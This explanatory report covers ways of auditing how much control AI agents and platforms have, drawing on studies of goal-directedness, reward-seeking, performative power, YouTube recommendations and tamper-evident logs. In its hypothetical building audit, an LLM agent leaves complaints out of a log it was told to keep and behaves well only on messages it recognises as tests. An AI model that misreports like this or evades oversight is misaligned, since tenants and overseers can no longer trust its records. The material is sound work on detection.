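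The method assumes that models try their hardest on the small tasks. It also covers only the goal in the prompt, while auditors often look for goals that nobody assigned. A model that stops measuring early may be pursuing another goal that it learned in training, such as finishing quickly.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing for such a goal. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model, navigate grids to a goal square. In some grids a locked door blocked the way, and the model always fetched the key first. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The key was no longer useful, so the model wasn't collecting it purely as a means of reaching the goal square.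 The researchers suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

To look for reasons behind the model's mistakes, the researchers also trained a small neural network to reconstruct the model's internal map of the grid from its activations, the numbers it computes while processing the prompt. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map, so many errors may have come from a mistaken map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. Some of the agreement could be chance, since several moves are often equally good on an open grid. The share was 88% on grids with few walls but only 37% in mazes. Changing the activations at a single layer did not change the model's moves, so the researchers have not shown that the model uses this map.

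*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tests whether a model aims to please whatever grades it during training, a goal that developers would not want. If a model learns that its grader prefers a certain coding style and adopts that style, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may assume that users like the style too. The researchers therefore train the model on made-up documents in which the grader wants one thing and users want another, a method they call contrastive synthetic document finetuning. A model that seeks reward should then do what it believes the grader wants. The researchers cite a 2025 experiment in which models were trained on similar documents about the preferences of reward models (programs that score a model's answers during training) and then behaved in line with those preferences.

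The contrastive method resembles a mechanism intervention, but it changes the model's beliefs about the consequences of its actions, not the consequences themselves. Because the beliefs come from training rather than the prompt, the model has less reason to suspect a test. The researchers note that the method isn't specific to reward-seeking. If a language model ran a building's heating and cooling, an auditor could train one copy to believe the heating and cooling connections are swapped and another to believe they are normal. If the copies sent opposite commands in the same weather, the model would be choosing its commands for their effect on the temperature, or on something that depends on it.

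## Running the measurement on a deployed AI system

An online platform affects millions of people, each a little differently, whereas a building has one temperature. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) proposes a measure of capacity for such platforms.

### Performative power

Let z(u) be what person u does now, such as how many hours they spend on a certain kind of video. Let z_f(u) be what they would do if the platform took action f, such as switching to a new ranking algorithm. Performative power is

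P = max over f of the average over all people of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

where dist measures how far apart two behaviors are. P is the most the platform could change people's behavior, on average, by any single action on the analyst's list.

Unlike empowerment, performative power is measured in the units of the behavior itself and depends on what the platform is doing now. In the heating example, each hour plays the role of a person. If the compensating agent is running, the largest possible change comes from switching to the faulty agent, which would move the temperature by two degrees every hour, so P is 2 degrees. With the same equipment, P is only 1 degree if the idle agent is running, because no switch can then move the temperature by more than that.

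Changes in opposite directions don't cancel in P. The vent that doubles the weather's effect has an average causal effect of zero, but P includes the one-degree change in temperature that opening it causes every hour. An experiment usually can't measure individual changes, because nobody can observe the same person under two algorithms at once. It can measure the difference between the averages of two groups, which is never larger than the average size of the individual changes. An experiment on one action therefore gives a lower bound on P.

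Hardt and colleagues get such a bound from the order in which a platform displays items. Suppose the platform scores every item for each viewer and shows the two best, with the higher-scoring one on top. A small change to the scores could then swap the two items for every viewer, so the swap is an action the platform could take. If swapping changes the average probability of a click on the item that was on top by β, then P is at least β.

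An earlier study of search advertising gives a value for β. The search engine ordered ads by a score, so the researchers could compare ads that barely won the first slot with ads that barely missed it. The first slot earned 0.0048 more clicks per display, a 21% increase over the second slot's average of 0.023. Hardt and colleagues conclude that the search engine had substantial power over which ads people clicked.

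The bound is conservative in one respect, because it ignores the clicks that the other ad gains or loses. But it assumes that the ads one person sees don't affect what another person clicks. The comparison also covers only ads with nearly equal scores, so applying it to all ads assumes that a swap would have a similar effect when the scores are further apart. Hardt and colleagues also point out that power isn't the same as harm, so showing that these clicks hurt anyone would take a separate argument.

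### Steering, competition and personalization

A platform that predicts what people will watch can become more accurate in two ways. It can learn more about people as they are, or it can make them more predictable, for example by rewarding creators whose videos are all alike. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, call these learning and steering. When a new model replaces an old one,

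error after the switch = new model's error on people as they behaved before + change in that error when people respond.

Learning reduces the first term and steering reduces the second. *Performative Power* proves that a platform that only learns from past data has an error at most 4LP above the lowest it could achieve by also steering, where L is the most the error can change per unit of change in behavior. The platform therefore has little to gain from steering when P is small. A large P gives it an opportunity to steer, but an auditor still has to find out whether it does.

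Competition lowers P and personalization raises it. Hardt and colleagues model a service that accepts anyone who meets a standard, such as a video site that promotes videos above a set length. Creators will meet the standard if doing so costs them less than they gain from using the site instead of their best alternative. If the analyst measures changes in behavior by what they cost the creators, P can't exceed twice that gain, so better alternatives reduce the site's power.

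A single standard moves only the creators who are close to it. If the site can set a separate standard for each creator, it can push all of them as far as they are willing to go, which gives the highest possible P. With two identical sites, P falls to zero in this model. Each site lowers its standard to attract creators until it barely breaks even. At that point, it would make a loss if it went lower and lose every creator to the other site if it went higher. Real creators with a large following on one site can't leave so easily, so competition between real platforms probably reduces power by less.

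The experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues can be read as a more recent lower bound. It puts P at no less than 0.12 standard deviations of political attitude for people who began with the chronological feed, but gives no such bound for those who began with the algorithmic feed. As in the building, the platform's power depended on people's starting point, in this case which feed they began with.

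### Counterfactual bots on YouTube

Outside researchers usually can't change a platform's algorithm, but they can control the accounts that use it. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) had bots (automated accounts) replay real viewing histories from a US panel of 87,988 people.

For each of 125 histories, four bots first watched the same 60 videos in the same order, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then continued with the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three followed fixed rules: play the top video in the sidebar, a random one of the sidebar's first 30, or a random one of the homepage's first 15. The researchers defined

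user preference = partisanship of the person's videos − partisanship of the videos chosen by the rule.

This gap was positive for all three rules, so following recommendations alone led to less partisan viewing than the person's own choices. It would have been negative for right-wing viewers if recommendations were pulling them to the right. In a regression that controlled for viewing history, the baseline gap was 0.047 for the homepage, 0.029 for the top sidebar video and 0.016 for random sidebar videos, on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.08. Each far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003. The gap didn't grow or shrink as the bots watched more videos, so there was no sign that recommendations became steadily more extreme.

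Heavy viewers of far-right videos supplied 93 of the 125 histories, although their histories made up only about 1% of the panel's. The researchers oversampled them because a random sample would have contained too few.

Another test measured how quickly YouTube adapts when someone's viewing changes. After bots switched from far-right to moderate videos, far-right recommendations practically disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, whether the bots had first watched 30 far-right videos or 120. The homepage changed more slowly. A few far-right videos still appeared there 90 videos after the switch, and the change was more gradual for bots with a longer far-right history.

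The formula doesn't cleanly separate the user's influence from the recommender's. The person's recorded choices may already reflect years of YouTube's recommendations. If the recommender had once introduced someone to far-right channels and the person came to like them, this design would count watching those channels as the person's own preference. Bots also have no opinions, so they can't show whether the videos persuade anybody. And no bot used a version of YouTube without a recommender, so the study doesn't show what people would watch without one.

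In a preprint with the same title, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) list other limits. The results apply only to YouTube after its 2019 algorithm changes, and the histories come only from desktop computers. The bots went through months of viewing in two or three days. The partisanship scores describe whole channels, not single videos.

The bots and the experiment on X changed different things. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) recommends stating, for any such audit, what the auditor changes, which outcome matters, and how to turn that outcome into a number. An auditor can change the recommendations, one user's behavior or other users' behavior.

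The last two show how much control users have over the system. Sharma and colleagues define reachability as the highest probability a user can achieve, by changing their own ratings, of being recommended a certain item. Stability is how little other people's ratings can change that user's recommendations. A standard recommender based on matrix factorization, which predicts ratings from a few hidden traits of users and items, had higher reachability but lower stability than one based on a recurrent neural network.

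### An audit of the building

Suppose a language model now runs the building. It can set the heating and cooling, read the thermometer and the energy bill, and answer tenants' messages. It also keeps the complaint log, and the manager has told it to record every complaint about the temperature. Since the agent took over, the log has gone from 20 new complaints a week to two. The agent may be holding the temperature at 20 degrees, or it may be leaving complaints out of the log.

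The auditor first lists the variables, starting with temperature, energy cost and logged complaints, then goes through the agent's tools and adds anything else the agent can write to or switch on. The auditor also needs a record of complaints that the agent can't edit, such as copies from the tenants' mailboxes. The baseline is the building with the agent disconnected and every message going straight to the log.

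The log must include every field that the rules depend on. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, prove that if a field is missing, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent followed the rules that depend on it, however many entries the log has. If only staff may close a complaint, for instance, the log must record who closed each one. They also rank logs by how well they resist tampering, from unprotected logs through append-only and cryptographically linked ones to signed ones. In their tests, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible for a heating system. But an agent can still fail to enter a complaint in a signed log, so the auditor also needs the mailboxes.

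**The auditor removes variables the agent can't affect.** To find them, the auditor tries each type of command in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system with simulated tenants, and records which variables respond. The weather and the price of electricity don't respond, so the auditor removes them. The number of logged complaints stays, because the agent can change it without changing anything in the building. With hundreds of variables, the algorithms for finding exogenous variables can do some of this sorting.

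In a tenth of the hours, the auditor replaces the agent's command with a coin flip between heating and cooling by one degree. A month of this gives about 36 hours of heating and 36 of cooling, enough to measure the two-degree difference between them with a standard error of 0.24 degrees. The auditor also sends a random tenth of tenants' messages straight to the log. If a much larger share of these messages than of the others reaches the log, the agent is filtering the others.

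When trials are expensive, the auditor should spend them where the logs are thin. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, choose the trials that minimize

mismatch = Σ (frequency under the agent being audited)² / (frequency in the data),

where the sum runs over every combination of situation and action. The mismatch is 1 if the data match the agent perfectly, and the upper limit on the squared error of a performance estimate is proportional to the mismatch divided by the number of runs.

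Suppose the auditor has 900 hours of logs from an old version that compensated in 10% of hours and otherwise did nothing. The auditor wants to predict how well a new version that always compensates will perform. The mismatch is 2 × 0.5² / 0.05 = 10. Another 100 hours of the old version would lower the error limit by a tenth. Testing the new version for those 100 hours instead would lower the mismatch to 5.3 and roughly halve the error limit. If the old version had never compensated, no amount of its logs would have helped. Li and colleagues found that their trial design gave more accurate estimates than other designs in two simulated tasks and in a test based on real driving logs.

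**Disturb each candidate separately.** A fan heater on its own meter warms the building by a degree. An extra charge adds $10 a day to the energy bill. Volunteers send 20 extra complaints about the temperature. The auditor makes these changes at different times and records how much of each one remains after the agent has had time to respond. An agent with a feedback gain of 9 leaves a tenth of any disturbance to the variable it defends, so three possible agents would give these results:

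| What remains of the disturbance | Agent that holds the temperature | Agent that holds down the cost | Agent that suppresses complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 degree of extra heat | 0.1 degrees | 1 degree | 1 degree |
| $10 a day of extra cost | $10 | $1 | $10 |
| 20 extra complaints | 20 in the log | 20 in the log | 2 in the log |

The manager's log would look equally good with the first agent and the third. If someone counted every tenant without a logged complaint as satisfied, the log would also make the satisfaction floor look higher than it is.

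A more careful agent might hold the temperature and also hide the remaining complaints. To find out whether its goal is the right temperature or a short complaint log, the auditor can ask tenants in half of the rooms to send complaints to an outside phone line for a few weeks, and tell the agent about the change. An agent whose goal is the right temperature will treat both halves alike. If the agent lets the temperature drift only in the rooms whose complaints no longer reach its log, it was controlling the temperature to keep the log short.

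**The report should give the result with its baseline.** For the third agent, it might give a temperature variance of 1.0 with the agent disconnected and 0.9 with it acting, for a stability ratio of 1.1 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.65). It would also record that 2 of the 20 extra complaints reached the log, compared with all 20 when messages bypassed the agent. The report should also include the dates, the weather, the size and speed of each disturbance, and any backup systems that were running.

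### How many readings

The interval in that report assumes 100 independent, normally distributed readings with the agent connected and 100 without it. The true ratio of variances then lies within a factor of about

exp(1.96 × √(4 / (n − 1)))

of the measured ratio 95% of the time, where n is the number of readings per condition.

| Readings per condition | Factor |
|---|---|
| 25 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 1.5 |
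| 400 | 1.2 |
| 1,700 | 1.1 |

With 100 readings, a measured ratio of 10 means the true ratio is probably between 6.7 and 15. This is easily enough to show that the agent steadies the temperature, but not to rank it above an agent that scored 8.

Hourly readings from a real building aren't independent. If the correlation between one hour's temperature and the next is 0.9, and it falls by 10% with each extra hour between readings, the auditor needs about 950 hourly readings, or 40 days per condition, to learn as much about the variance as 100 independent readings would show. Occasional extreme readings also widen the interval. With a kurtosis of 9, compared with 3 for a normal distribution, the factor for 100 readings rises from 1.5 to about 2.2.

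### What access each step needs

| Step | Access |
|---|---|
| List the variables | Prompt, tools, permissions and logs |
| Drop what the agent can't touch | Sandbox |
| Randomize actions | Live system, with authority to replace commands |
| Disturb the temperature or the complaints | The building and some willing tenants |
| Retrain the agent to test its aims | The developer's training tools |

An outsider with no access to the model can carry out the fourth step, much as the YouTube researchers worked only through accounts. Retraining requires the developer's cooperation, and some developers have recently begun to give evaluators access.

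Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Сизов's Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), gives more of the terms. The six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in a few categories agreed in advance, such as customer data. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

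In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls. Their access is limited to an agreed scope, and they may publicly explain those limits. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

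NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the program appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he would grant. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is reasonable for a security flaw. But if OpenAI changes the agent before publication, the measurement will describe a system that no longer runs, so the assessors should state which version they tested.

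Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. For measuring control, a useful standard would include permission to replace some of a running agent's actions at random. Access to the developer's offices doesn't give evaluators that permission for an agent in someone else's building, because the building's owner must also agree. A four-month evaluation would also be too short to measure an effect that takes six months to appear.

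### Agents that suspect a test

Models now often suspect they are being tested, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this as one reason why testing only the finished model isn't enough. If an agent behaves differently when it suspects a test, every measurement in the audit can be misleading.

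Suppose the third agent logs every message it identifies as a test and a tenth of the rest. If it identifies half of the volunteers' complaints as tests, 11 of the 20 will reach the log instead of 2. The auditor will still discover the filtering, but will greatly underestimate it. If the agent identifies all of them, all 20 will reach the log and the auditor will find no filtering.

The log can be checked against the tenants' mailboxes. If it contains 55% of the volunteers' complaints but only 10% of the ones tenants sent on their own, the agent is telling the two apart. The volunteers' messages should resemble real complaints in wording, timing and number, and it helps if the volunteers are actual tenants.

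Physical disturbances are harder for an agent to recognize as tests than sandboxes are, because a degree of heat from a hidden fan heater looks the same on the thermometer as a degree from a crowded meeting room. Disturbances that nobody arranged, such as a cold front or a power cut, are better still, though the auditor can't choose when they come. Randomized commands should stay within the equipment's normal range so that they don't reveal the test either. Evidence that an agent suppresses complaints under test is strong, because the agent had every reason to behave well. A clean result is weaker evidence, and its weight depends on how likely the agent was to notice the test.

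### Variables nobody listed, slow effects and many copies

The agent could also keep the log short by answering complaints so unpleasantly that tenants stop writing. Every message would still reach the log, so the auditor couldn't detect this from the volunteers' complaints. The tenants' willingness to complain matters here, but it wasn't on the list of variables. The auditor would find it only by asking tenants whether they had been too cold and whether they had told anyone.

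To search more broadly, the auditor can record as many variables as possible and compare them with the agent connected and disconnected. With 200 variables and a 5% significance level, about ten will seem to respond by chance. The auditor should therefore use new data to retest any variables that seem to respond before disturbing them one by one.

Tenants may take months to give up complaining, and such slow effects need long trials. If one reading takes three months, 100 readings with the agent and 100 without it would take 50 years in a single building. With 200 buildings, the same comparison takes three months. This works only if what happens in one building doesn't affect the others. Hardt and colleagues make the same assumption about viewers of ads.

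An audit of one agent can miss how much its copies control together. Suppose 1,000 buildings share a power grid, and each has an agent that is equally likely to raise or lower demand by 10 kilowatts every hour. If the agents choose independently, total demand varies with a standard deviation of 316 kilowatts. If they all run the same model and read the same forecast, and so make the same choice, the standard deviation is 10,000 kilowatts. An audit of any single building would give the same result in both cases. Hardt and colleagues find the same pattern among firms. When many firms share a population equally, each has only a small part of a monopoly's performative power, but if they collude, together they have all of it.

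Comparing individual buildings can also give the wrong answer. If the agents in half of the buildings save enough electricity to lower its price, the other half may use more, which makes the agents seem to save more than they do. An auditor can reduce this problem by switching the agents on or off in whole towns with separate grids. Each town then counts as one independent reading, so 1,000 buildings in 20 towns give 20 readings.
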